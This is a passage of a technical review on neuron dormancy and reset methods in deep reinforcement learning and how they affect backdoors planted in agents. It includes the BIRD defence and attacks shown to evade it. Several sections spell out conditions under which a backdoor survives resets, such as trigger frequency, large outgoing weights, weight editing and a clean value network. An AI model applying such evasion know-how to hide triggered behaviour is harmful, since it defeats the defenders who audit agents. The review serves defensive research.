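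One reason for the mismatch is that neurons can be active and still add little. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) points out that dormancy mainly captures neurons with low activity and misses rectifier neurons whose summed input is always positive. These neurons pass that sum on unchanged, so they no longer help the network represent nonlinear relationships. Dormancy can also miss duplicate neurons. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) explains that two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients and so stay identical. Both can have high scores, even though the pair can't represent anything that a single neuron couldn't.

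Reducing dormancy does not guarantee good performance either. *PRIME* (2026) trained groups of simulated drones to provide emergency communications. With MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents, 40–45% of neurons became dormant even though the objective never changed. Two reset methods kept the share at 10–18%, but return still dropped suddenly with one of them.

#### Lost gradients

Some explanations focus on the training signal. A neuron whose gradients are zero cannot adapt to a new task, but gradients can also become less useful throughout a network. *SingularClip* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, which may point in the wrong direction after the task changes. In networks with normalisation layers, growing weights make each update smaller relative to the weights, much like lowering the learning rate.

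Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, derive another kind of decline, which comes from the replay memory. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the stored data. If the network already fits the older data as well as it can, those data produce no gradient. The gradient at the start of the new episode is then multiplied by 1/k, which shrinks as training goes on. This result leaves out the effect of changing targets, which the full formula does not scale down in the same way. The share of new data also stops shrinking once a memory of fixed size is full. PPO discards each batch after using it, so this mechanism does not apply to it directly.

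#### Rank

Feature rank often falls when neurons become dormant, which makes sense because a neuron that always outputs zero adds no direction to the features. Sokar and colleagues found that resetting dormant neurons raised the effective rank of DQN agents on Demon Attack from 449 to 471. However, Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether one causes the other. A high rank can also be misleading. In *PRIME*, the MAPPO agents had a higher rank than agents with resets but no better policy, apparently because weak, noisy activations inflated the rank.

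#### Curvature

Lyle and colleagues instead found that plasticity loss was closely connected to changes in the curvature of the loss landscape, which describes how a network's error changes with its weights. Where this landscape curves sharply, a training step of the usual size can overshoot. In their experiments, plasticity loss often occurred without any saturated neurons. Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023), attributed it to a fall in the number of directions in which the landscape curves. They found that none of the earlier explanations, including dormancy, held in all of their test settings.

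Sharp curvature cannot be the only problem. Klein and colleagues describe a test on Atari by Lee and colleagues that used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an optimiser that smooths the landscape by seeking weights whose error stays low when they change slightly. SAM greatly reduced sharpness, but resets produced higher returns even though they left the landscape much sharper than SAM did.

#### Getting stuck in old solutions

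*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) proposes the Optimization-Centric Plasticity hypothesis. It holds that weights that were optimal for an old task can be a poor local optimum for the new one, meaning that no small change improves them although much better weights exist. The network then has to adapt with its remaining weights and may learn to silence the stuck neurons, which would make dormancy a symptom of the poor local optimum.

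He's main experiment used two networks trained with PPO for 20 million steps to estimate values for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. One network had many dormant neurons and the other had few. He then trained both on an unrelated task, predicting the result of a made-up formula with 17 inputs. Both learned about as well as a randomly initialised network. He concludes that plasticity loss depends on the task and that the dormant network still had its capacity to learn.

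This seems to contradict the distillation test of Sokar and colleagues, in which the new task came from the same game as the old one. The two results could both hold if old solutions interfere mainly with similar tasks. In 2020, Igl and colleagues similarly found that somewhat useful features did more harm than useless ones. A simpler explanation is that the formula task had only 1,000 training examples, so a network with many dormant neurons may still have had enough working ones to learn it. The task's inputs were also randomly generated, so neurons that were dormant on the robot's states may have responded to those inputs.

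He also proves that a neuron has a dormancy score of zero exactly when its output has zero gradient on all the inputs and is zero on at least one of them. This gradient measures how the output changes with the neuron's input, whereas training depends on how the error changes with the weights. Both are zero for a rectifier whose summed input is negative. But a Tanh neuron that outputs zero can still receive a gradient on its incoming weights, so the theorem does not show that dormant neurons in Tanh networks have stopped learning. Because the theorem proves only an equivalence, it also does not show whether dormancy causes the zero gradient or results from it.

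The evidence fits several mechanisms better than a single one, and poor performance may have another cause. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC agents with noisy observations and actions. Plasticity loss was strongest early in training, but in the hardest noisy settings the main problem was unstable value learning.

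### Dormant on which inputs?

The dormancy score is an average over a set of inputs, so a neuron can be dormant on one set and active on another. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this dependence among the measure's main limitations. Sokar and colleagues found about the same percentage of dormant neurons with samples of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024 states, so a small sample is enough to estimate the percentage on the agent's usual experience. Their result doesn't show whether the same neurons would be dormant on other kinds of input.

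Whether a neuron that responds to a backdoor trigger counts as dormant depends on the inputs used to score it. A neuron might output zero on clean states and be ten times as active as its layer's average on triggered ones. Its score on clean states alone would be zero. If 0.025% of the states contain the trigger, as in the training data that Kiourti and colleagues poisoned, its score over all the data would be about 0.0025, so it would still count as dormant at τ = 0.025. But scores usually come from small samples. A random sample of 64 states has a 1.6% chance of including a triggered one, which would raise the neuron's score to about 0.16, above even a threshold of 0.1.

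A neuron that helps the agent recover from a rare emergency also looks dormant if the sample contains no emergencies, and the dormancy score cannot distinguish it from a neuron that serves a backdoor.

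## ReDo and later rules for resetting neurons (2023–2026)

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", uses the dormancy score to decide which neurons to reset. Sokar and colleagues designed it to keep agents able to learn, not to remove backdoors. But it would also reset a dormant neuron that serves a backdoor.

### How ReDo works

ReDo has two main settings. The threshold τ determines how inactive a neuron must be before ReDo resets it, and the reset interval F is the number of training steps between checks. The algorithm runs alongside normal training:

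1. Update the network in the usual way.
2. After every F steps, take a batch of states and compute the dormancy score of every neuron in every hidden layer.
3. If a neuron's score is at or below τ, replace its incoming weights with random values from the distribution used at the start of training.
4. Set that neuron's outgoing weights to zero.
5. Go back to step 1.

For DQN, Sokar and colleagues checked for dormant neurons every 1,000 steps and computed the scores from 64 states. They chose these settings after trying intervals from 1,000 to 100,000 steps and thresholds from 0 to 0.1 on five Atari games. A threshold of 0.1 worked best at high replay ratios, and they used 0.025 at DQN's normal ratio. A higher threshold selects more neurons, including some that still contribute a little to the agent's behaviour.

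Step 4 prevents the reset from disturbing the agent. A neuron that outputs zero on all ordinary states adds nothing to the next layer on those states. Its new incoming weights make it active again, so non-zero outgoing weights $v_k$ would pass on a random signal. With $v_k = 0$, the neuron still adds nothing, so at τ = 0 the reset leaves the network's output on the sampled states unchanged. At a small τ, it changes the output only slightly. On five Atari games, random outgoing weights led to lower performance than zeros.

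The neuron can still learn after the reset. Its outgoing weights can change as soon as it is active, and its incoming weights start to change once the outgoing weights are no longer zero.

The same reset can greatly change the output on a triggered state. If the neuron outputs 5.0 there, the reset cuts its contribution from $5v_k$ to zero, as if a defender had pruned it. The reset also replaces the incoming weights that detected the trigger, so the backdoor does not return just because the outgoing weights grow again.

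### Effects on learning

Sokar and colleagues first tested ReDo with DQN on 17 Atari games. They raised the replay ratio from the usual 0.25 to 0.5, 1 and 2, and trained each agent for 10 million frames. At higher ratios, ordinary DQN's performance collapsed, but agents with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. ReDo also helped when DQN had a deeper network, and when its training targets used the rewards of three steps instead of one.

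The results were similar for DrQ(ε), trained on 26 Atari games for only 400,000 steps at replay ratios from 1 to 8. ReDo improved its performance at the higher ratios.

These gains matter because more updates per step allow an agent to learn from less play. In another DQN test, every agent received the same total number of updates. With ReDo, an agent with a replay ratio of 1 performed almost the same as one with a ratio of 0.25, despite playing only a quarter as much, but performance dropped without ReDo.

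Sokar and colleagues also compared ReDo with two simpler methods on the 17 games, at a replay ratio of 1. These were the periodic reset of Nikishin and colleagues, which for Atari re-initialises a whole layer near the network's output, and weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every update. After tuning, the two methods performed about equally well, and ReDo outperformed both. A likely reason is that resetting a whole layer also discards useful neurons, and the agent needs many updates to recover.

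With SAC on four simulated-robot tasks from MuJoCo, ReDo left performance unchanged, while whole-network resets and weight decay lowered it in most cases. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the networks were already larger than these tasks required. When they used smaller networks for Ant, a four-legged robot, average return rose with ReDo from 3,964 to 4,472 at half the usual width and from 2,016 to 2,115 at a quarter. These gains are weak evidence because the results varied so much between runs.

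The robot tests also used a much milder version of ReDo, which checked neurons every 200,000 steps in a run of one million and reset only those with a score of exactly zero. More frequent resets with a higher threshold could still help or harm. The result matters for backdoor defence because Ma and colleagues (2026) also used small networks and short lists of numbers as inputs. The owner of such an agent may gain little performance from ReDo and would need another reason to install it.

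In one Atari experiment, Sokar and colleagues reset a share of neurons every 1,000 steps, starting at 10% and falling to zero. Performance collapsed when they reset random neurons or the most active ones, but not when they reset the least active. A defender who doesn't know where a backdoor is therefore can't keep resetting random neurons during training and expect the agent to recover.

Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on several tasks at once while gradually removing their smallest weights. This reduced the number of dormant neurons, and the agents performed competitively with agents that used ReDo or layer resets.

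### What ReDo would do to a backdoor

Ma and colleagues (2026) measured ReDo's effect on backdoors in trained agents. An invented example helps explain what that effect depends on. A layer has five neurons whose average activations on clean states are 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The fifth neuron carries a backdoor and outputs 5.0 on every triggered state, while the other four respond the same way to triggered and clean states.

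On clean states, the layer's average activation is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, and dividing each neuron's activation by 0.5 gives its score. If a share p of the batch contains the trigger, the fifth neuron's average rises to 5p and the layer's average to 0.5 + p, so

$$s_5 = \frac{5p}{0.5 + p}$$

The table gives the scores for three batches:

| Neuron | No triggered states | 0.4% triggered | 2% triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
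| 1 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 5 (backdoor) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

At τ = 0.1, ReDo resets only the fifth neuron in the first two cases and no neuron in the third. It does not reset the backdoor neuron when more than about 1% of the batch contains the trigger.

When batches are small, whether ReDo resets the fifth neuron also depends on chance. A single triggered state in a batch of 64 is enough to prevent a reset. But if 2% of all stored states contain the trigger, a random batch of 64 has a 27% chance of containing none, and ReDo would then reset the neuron. The chance that this happens at least once in ten checks is about 96%, so small random batches make it harder for a backdoor neuron to avoid being reset.

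The example assumes rectifiers, because a Tanh neuron cannot output 5.0. If the fifth neuron could reach only 1.0, the trigger would have to appear in about 5% of the batch to raise the neuron's score above 0.1. Bounded activations therefore make it harder for a rare trigger to keep a neuron from being reset, although a Tanh neuron is also less likely to be idle on clean states.

If the second neuron instead carries the backdoor as well as part of the ordinary task, its score stays above 1.5 in all three cases, so ReDo never resets it at τ = 0.1. On clean states, a threshold high enough to reset it would also reset the third, fourth and fifth neurons, leaving only the first of the five.

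A backdoor may return even after a successful reset, because ReDo changes the network but not the training data. In injection from scratch, the attacker is still poisoning the agent's experience, so training can rebuild the backdoor before the next check. It may use the neuron that ReDo has just reset, which is now free to learn, or a different one. If the defender instead resets a finished agent that the attacker can no longer influence, later training on clean experience contains nothing that would teach the network the response again.

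### Measuring more than activity

ReDo's score measures only how active a neuron is. It doesn't measure how strongly the next layer uses the neuron's output or whether the neuron is still learning. Other reset methods take one or both into account.

#### Outgoing weights

Continual backpropagation is slightly older than ReDo, with a first version in 2021. It gives each neuron a utility, which combines the neuron's activity with the size of its outgoing weights. After each step, the algorithm updates the utility as a running average:

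$$u \leftarrow \eta\,u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |v_k|$$

Here η determines how slowly old values fade. A weakly active neuron can thus have high utility if its outgoing weights are large. At each step the algorithm re-initialises a tiny proportion of the neurons with low utility, whereas ReDo resets every neuron at or below the threshold at each periodic check.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested continual backpropagation with PPO on a simulated ant learning to walk forwards. Even when the task never changed, ordinary PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's neurons eventually became dormant. Continual backpropagation largely prevented the decline, even when the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps.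 They combined it with a slight penalty on large weights, because without the penalty its performance depended heavily on the exact settings.

The results show that PPO can also suffer from severe dormancy, but not that utility is a better selection rule than ReDo's score. Sokar and colleagues compared the two on the same reset schedule and found similar results on Atari, but they did not use the running average, so they did not test the full algorithm.

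Small changes to the utility formula can change which neurons are reset. *CBPNet* (2025) adds up the outgoing weights before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative weights cancel. A neuron that raises one action's value with a weight of +3 and lowers another's with −3 then has zero utility, although it strongly affects the agent's choice.

*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the formula to Tanh networks by replacing |h| with $1 - h^2$, the slope of Tanh, because a Tanh neuron with an output close to 1 or −1 can hardly learn. This version favours neurons with outputs near zero, which ReDo would call dormant.

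#### Gradients

A later method, ReGraMa, uses the same reset step as ReDo but selects neurons by the size of their gradients. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed it because activity had become a poor guide in newer networks. They give three reasons:

- Residual networks add the outputs of several branches, so the final activation does not show how much each branch contributed.
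- With activation functions other than the rectifier, an output near zero does not mean that a neuron has stopped learning.
- Normalisation layers rescale the values in a layer, so a neuron's activation no longer reflects that neuron alone.

With $g_i(x)$ for the gradient that neuron i receives on input x, its score is

$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|g_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|g_k(x)|}$$

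ReGraMa resets the neuron if $G_i \leq \tau$. Training computes these gradients anyway, so the method adds little work.

For networks of ordinary layers with rectifiers, Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron with a dormancy score of zero also has a gradient score of zero. The paper defines the gradient score using the gradient at the neuron's output, but the proof uses the gradient that reaches its incoming weights. The gradient at a silent neuron's output can be nonzero, because the error can still depend on that output, even when no gradient reaches the incoming weights that would reactivate the neuron.

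In a simple image classifier, ReGraMa and ReDo worked about equally well. In BRO-net, a residual network with normalisation, ReDo missed neurons with weak gradients and reset many with strong ones. ReGraMa achieved higher returns than ReDo on four difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids. Pruning the neurons ReGraMa chose also reduced performance less than pruning those chosen by activity.

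Liu, Wu and colleagues also replaced the rectifiers of a SAC agent with Tanh or sigmoid functions. ReDo then performed much worse, sometimes worse than no resets. ReGraMa did better, but with Tanh the share of inactive neurons still gradually rose during training. These results come from only four runs on one task, but they suggest a risk for backdoor defence. The main agents of Ma and colleagues (2026) use Tanh, and a reset that removes a backdoor could also harm such an agent's normal performance.

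#### Activity and gradients together

Reset Silent Neuron (ReSiN), from *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, resets a neuron only if it has both low activity and a small gradient. The rationale is that a nearly inactive neuron may still be learning something useful, and one with a small gradient may already be useful. The gradient measures how the network's output changes with the neuron's incoming weights. It doesn't depend on the training error, so a small error alone doesn't make a neuron look inactive.

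The paper tested ReSiN with PPO agents that choose the resolution of streamed video. When the available bandwidth switched between high and low, ReSiN reached a quality score of 0.504, compared with 0.406 for a reset based only on neuron activity and 0.181 for ordinary PPO. Each score is an average of only two runs.

On recorded internet connections, the differences were much smaller:

| Reset rule | Average quality | Dormant neurons |
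|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 16.9% |
| Low activity | 0.877 | 5.8% |
| Small gradient | 0.854 | 14.8% |
| Both (ReSiN) | 0.891 | 8.1% |

Each quality score has an uncertainty of about 0.045, so the order of the four rules could be due to chance. But the activity-only rule removed more dormant neurons than any other rule and barely improved quality.

*PRIME* extends this approach to teams of drones that share one network, and uses the gradient of the actual training error. It provides direct evidence that neurons with low activity do not always have small gradients. In the first layer of the drones' policy network, about 45% of the neurons had low activity, but only about 17% had small gradients. Resetting neurons based on activity alone would have interrupted learning in at least half of the neurons selected, and at times in at least 90%. Dormancy also depended on which drone's observations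 the network processed. In the policy layers, 5% to 18% of neurons were dormant for some drones but not for others.

### Keeping what the network has learned

Some later methods change the reset itself. One of these, ReBorn, is for teams of agents that learn to cooperate. In these systems, each agent's own network estimates the value of its actions, and a mixing network, needed only during training, combines the estimates into a value for the whole team. Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization* that most dormant neurons were in the mixing network, where a few over-active neurons produced much of their layer's total activity.

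ReBorn spreads the work of these over-active neurons. It calls a neuron over-active if its score is at least 3 and dormant if its score is at most 0.1. For each over-active neuron, it picks a few dormant ones in the same layer and gives them scaled copies of its weights. Suppose the over-active neuron has the summed input z and an outgoing weight v. Each of the neurons that now share its work, including the original, multiplies the incoming weights by a random factor $\beta_i$ and the outgoing weight by $\alpha_i/\beta_i$, where the $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. A rectifier satisfies $f(\beta z) = \beta f(z)$ for positive β, so the neurons together contribute

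$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}\,v\,f(\beta_i z) = v\,f(z)\sum_i \alpha_i = v\,f(z)$$

which is what the original neuron contributed alone. ReBorn gives new random weights to any dormant neurons it did not pick.

ReBorn aims to preserve the team's preferences between actions, which ReDo doesn't guarantee. It led to better results than ReDo in StarCraft combat scenarios and in a task where several predators hunt together. When Qin and colleagues also applied it to the agents' own networks, performance fell for two of the three algorithms they tested.

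Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, go further and keep the old neuron. Their method, KNIFE, looks for neurons with gradients that are unusually small or large relative to their weights, and replaces each with three:

- a frozen copy of the old neuron
- a new neuron that can learn
- a frozen neuron that cancels the new one's initial output

At first, the network's output therefore stays the same on every input, not just on sampled states. KNIFE then gradually shrinks the frozen neurons and deletes them when their weights are close to zero.

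### Which rules would select a backdoor neuron?

The papers that proposed these later rules tested learning, not backdoors. Their definitions still allow a prediction for the simplest case, a neuron that responds only to the trigger. The table assumes that the defender computes the scores on clean states:

| Rule | Rectifier neuron, zero on clean states | Tanh neuron, near zero on clean states |
|---|---|---|
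| ReDo | Selected | Selected if its score is at most τ |
| Continual backpropagation | Selected, though perhaps not at once | Selected unless its outgoing weights are large |
| Continual backpropagation for Tanh | Does not apply | Probably kept |
| ReGraMa | Selected | Probably kept |
| ReSiN | Selected | Probably kept |
| ReBorn | Selected in the mixing network only | Selected in the mixing network only, if its score is at most 0.1 |

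The rules all reset idle rectifiers, which have neither activity nor a gradient. An idle Tanh neuron can still receive a strong gradient, in which case ReDo resets it, but ReGraMa and ReSiN treat it as still able to learn and leave it unchanged. ReGraMa and ReSiN may be better than ReDo at maintaining learning in a Tanh network but worse at removing a backdoor from it.

If the data contain triggered states, the outcome also depends on how well the agent has learned the backdoor. While the agent is still learning it, those states can produce strong gradients in the neuron, and a rule that protects neurons that are still learning will protect it. Once the agent reliably takes the target action, the training error may produce little gradient in the neuron. ReGraMa could then select the neuron for resetting, even if the trigger appears often enough to keep the neuron's activity above ReDo's threshold.

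Continual backpropagation is less affected by chance than ReDo, because its running average covers many steps. But large outgoing weights can protect a backdoor neuron from being replaced. In the five-neuron example, with the trigger in 0.4% of states, the backdoor neuron has an average activation of 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the fourth neuron. If the backdoor neuron's outgoing weights total more than five times the fourth neuron's, it has the higher utility, and the algorithm would replace the fourth neuron first. A backdoor neuron might well have large outgoing weights, since it has to override the agent's normal choice of action.

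ReBorn changes only the mixing network, so it would miss a backdoor in an agent's own network, which chooses the actions. If ReBorn were applied to the agent's network and an over-active neuron there responded to the trigger, it would copy the backdoor into several neurons. KNIFE would also preserve a backdoor at first, because its frozen copy responds to the trigger exactly as the old neuron did.

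A defender who receives a finished agent may not be able to use every rule. ReDo and ReSiN need only the network and a set of states. ReGraMa also needs a training error, so the defender must have rewards or run the agent in its environment. None of these rules would reliably select a backdoor neuron that is also active and learning during ordinary play, because they measure how active a neuron is or how much it learns, not whether it contributes to the backdoor.

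## BIRD, which resets the neurons a backdoor uses (2023)

*BIRD* ("Backdoor Identification and Removal for DRL"; Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is designed to remove backdoors from finished agents. It reconstructs a trigger and resets the neurons that respond to it most strongly, whereas ReDo and its successors choose neurons without looking for a trigger.

The defender has the trained policy, the value network that came with it, and a clean environment in which to run the agent. They can afford some retraining but cannot train a new agent. They don't know whether the agent has a backdoor, what the trigger might be or how the attacker altered the rewards. BIRD has four steps:

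1. Search for a small change to the input that the value network rates highly.
2. Add this change to every state in the clean environment. If the agent's real reward collapses, treat the agent as backdoored and the change as its trigger.
3. Reset the 10 to 30 neurons that the reconstructed trigger activates most.
4. Retrain the agent with the reconstructed trigger present, while keeping its behaviour on clean states close to what it was.

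### Reconstructing the trigger

Poisoned training affects the value network as well as the policy. The agent received very high rewards for the attacker's actions in triggered states, so its value network learned to expect high returns there. Chen and colleagues therefore look for the change Δ that raises the network's estimates most:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_s \rho(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\,Q(s+\Delta, a)\; -\; \lambda_1 R_1(\Delta)\; -\; \lambda_2 R_2(\Delta)$$

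Here ρ(s) is how often the agent visits state s, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of two penalties. $R_1$ adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, which favours a small patch. $R_2$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours a solid patch over scattered dots. (The paper prints both penalties with plus signs, which would reward large, scattered changes unless the λ values were negative.)

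The search doesn't adjust Δ directly. It draws a number p between 0 and 1 for each pixel from a beta distribution and changes the pixel by 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. A small network f(s) sets the shape of these distributions, so the reconstructed trigger can differ from state to state. The algorithm makes highly rated changes more probable, and finally uses the average change:

$$\Delta_s = \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + f(s)} - 1$$

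where α is a constant. The value network serves only to score each change. The search doesn't follow that network's gradient, because this could produce a pattern that fools the value network but has no effect on the agent's actions.

With a clean agent, the search should find a change that helps the agent or makes little difference. With a backdoored one, it should find a change that the value network rates highly but that ruins the agent's real performance. The second step measures this difference. If the agent's average real reward is $\bar\eta$ without the change and $\bar\eta_\Delta$ with it, then

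$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta_\Delta - \bar\eta}{\eta_{\max}}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in that environment. BIRD treats the agent as backdoored if φ is −0.9 or lower. An agent that falls from 600 points to 20 in a game where the largest difference is 600 has φ = −0.97. An agent that scored only 300 to begin with could not reach the threshold even if it fell to zero, so Chen and colleagues advise a less extreme threshold for agents that perform poorly.

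The BIRD paper tested detection on ten agents per scenario, five of them backdoored. The F1 score combines the share of flagged agents that really have a backdoor with the share of backdoored agents that the method flags. It was 1.0 for teams trained with the algorithm COMA and 0.909 for the Atari game Qbert, which corresponds to finding all five backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean agent. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a contest between two simulated humanoids, it was 0.667, the same as if all ten agents had been flagged. Judging agents by the size of the reconstructed trigger, as defences for classifiers often do, scored lower in all three scenarios, between 0.263 and 0.571.

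### Resetting and retraining

Chen and colleagues first tried retraining the agent on states containing the reconstructed trigger, using the real reward, so that it would learn not to respond to the trigger. The agent learned to handle the reconstructed trigger but usually still responded to the true one, because the two were not similar enough. Adding random variation to the reconstructed trigger did not solve the problem, and performance on clean states often fell.

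Two triggers that look different may still work through the same neurons. To test this, the BIRD paper compared the neurons most active under the reconstructed trigger with those most active under the true one, and found a large overlap. Resetting the first group could therefore damage the real backdoor even if the reconstruction is inaccurate.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because both triggers are overlaid on the same game screens. A neuron that is highly active on every screen would be near the top of both lists even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor. Comparing both lists with the most active neurons on clean screens would show how much of the overlap comes from such neurons.

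BIRD sets the values of the selected neurons to zero, whereas ReDo redraws a neuron's incoming weights at random. Zeroing may prevent retraining from reviving a neuron, because if its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, none of them receives a gradient. The reset would then amount to pruning.

The defender then retrains the whole network with PPO. Part of the experience contains the reconstructed trigger, and the agent learns from the real reward, which penalises harmful actions. On clean states, a constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one, which the attacker had every reason to make good there. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

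$$\text{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when both policies give every action the same probability, and grows as they diverge. Chen and colleagues prove that the two policies' returns in the clean environment differ by at most a constant times the largest KL divergence on any clean state. Limiting the divergence therefore limits how much ordinary performance the agent can lose.

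### The 2023 results

The tests covered nine scenarios. Four were Atari games with TrojDRL backdoors that do not aim for a particular action. Two were StarCraft combat tasks, in which the QMIX or COMA algorithm had trained teams to cooperate. The last three were two-player contests from *BACKDOORL*, where the trigger is a fixed sequence of moves by the opponent at the start of the game.

Chen and colleagues applied each defence to the five backdoored agents in each scenario and averaged the results over 1,000 games. In the triggered tests of Atari and StarCraft, the true trigger was present in every state. The table gives game scores for Atari and win rates for the rest:

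| Scenario | Clean, before | Clean, after BIRD | Triggered, before | Triggered, plain fine-tuning | Triggered, after BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 320 | 8 | 11 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 529 | 19 | 21 | 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 13,389 | 150 | 173 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 1,741 | 146 | 159 | 1,686 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% | 70.2% | 6.5% | 6.7% | 70.9% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% | 89.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% |
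| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 48.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% | 27.2% | 11.2% | 12.5% | 25.1% |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% | 44.2% | 22.5% | 21.5% | 43.1% |

Plain fine-tuning in the clean environment did almost nothing against the backdoor, as in the *BACKDOORL* tests. After BIRD, agents performed nearly as well with the trigger as without it. Performance on clean states fell only slightly in most scenarios. The largest drops were in Space Invaders, where the score fell by 13%, and in Run-To-Goal-Ants, where the win rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. The size of the Space Invaders drop is uncertain because scores in that game varied by almost 100 points between agents.

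These figures measure lost return rather than the attack success rate (ASR), so they show that the trigger no longer ruins the agent's performance, but not how often it still changes the agent's actions.

### How much did the resets contribute?

BIRD combines resets with retraining, so its success alone doesn't show that the resets matter. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the retraining without resets in three scenarios. With COMA, the win rate with the trigger present was 1.3% for the undefended agent, 6.7% after retraining alone and 90.7% after retraining with resets, so retraining alone produced only 6% of the improvement. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the corresponding rates were 16.5%, 29.5% and 46.7%, so retraining alone produced 43% of the improvement.

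The Qbert result is unclear because the paper reports 12,694 points with resets but "0.0%" without them, even though Qbert is measured by score, not win rate. If "0.0%" means zero points, the agent scored lower after retraining alone than the 150 points it scored with no defence.

This comparison is good evidence that resets helped in at least two scenarios, but it doesn't test whether the choice of neurons matters. Resetting 10 to 30 random neurons before the same retraining might also have weakened the backdoor enough for the agent to unlearn it. The defender also chooses the number of neurons for each agent by watching the first few rounds of retraining, so part of the benefit may come from tuning.

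### Attackers who prepare for BIRD

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks designed to evade BIRD, both on Space Invaders. In one, the trigger changed shape and position from state to state, which should make it harder to reconstruct. But the agent learned this backdoor badly. The trigger lowered its score only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the attacker prescribed an action, so the test provides little evidence of how well BIRD handles such triggers.

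In the other, the attacker trained the agent so that no neuron would stand out with a very high activation. The trigger still lowered the agent's score to 170, and BIRD raised it to 512 but reduced the score on clean states by 19 points. Keeping activations low therefore did not protect the backdoor from BIRD. It also made the attack weaker than the ordinary one, which had lowered the score to 19.

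Neither attack targets the value network, on which the whole method depends. A defender who downloads an agent gets its value network from the same source, so an attacker could supply one that was not trained on the altered rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would leave the trigger search without its signal.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Later work has criticised both the clean environment and the value network. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a successor that shares two authors with BIRD, argues that a clean environment is often unrealistic. To build one for a self-driving car, the defender would have to simulate real roads and traffic, which usually requires a specialised company, and an attacker could then get access to the simulator too. SHINE instead looks for the trigger in recordings of the agent failing in an environment that may contain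 it, then removes the backdoor by retraining the agent with a similar KL limit. The reset step may therefore matter less when the defender can identify the trigger accurately.

The clearest failure comes from Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*. They applied BIRD to agents with TrojDRL backdoors and to agents whose finished weights an attacker had edited directly, without any training. The table gives the average scores after BIRD:

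| Game | TrojDRL backdoor | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 548 | 263.5 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the second agent lost almost every point. A likely reason is that editing the policy's weights doesn't alter any rewards, so the value network doesn't learn to rate triggered states highly, which is the signal BIRD searches for.

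An attacker who does use rewards can also keep them within normal limits. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, tested BIRD against such an attack, which Rathbun and colleagues had published in 2025. They measured recovery, the share of the lost performance that a defence restores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{triggered, defended} - \text{triggered, undefended}}{\text{clean} - \text{triggered, undefended}}$$

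BIRD's recovery was 0.641 against the limited rewards, 0.737 when the trigger was a sequence of patches over four time steps, and 0.817 when it was a sequence of actions by a team of agents. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) cites 2025 work by Rathbun and colleagues as proof that attackers can easily evade BIRD. But a recovery of 0.641 suggests the evasion is only partial, at least in the games that Yu and colleagues used.

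For ordinary attacks, Yu and colleagues report a recovery of 0.883, close to the average of 0.889 calculated from the 2023 scores. In all eight scenarios that the two papers share, the recoveries calculated from their published scores differ by less than 0.002, although the agents performed very differently. With COMA, for example, undefended agents won 1.3% of triggered games in 2023 and 35.7% in 2026, yet BIRD's recovery was 0.975 both times. New experiments would normally vary more, so the 2026 figures for ordinary attacks look like the 2023 results scaled to new agents and should not count as independent confirmation.

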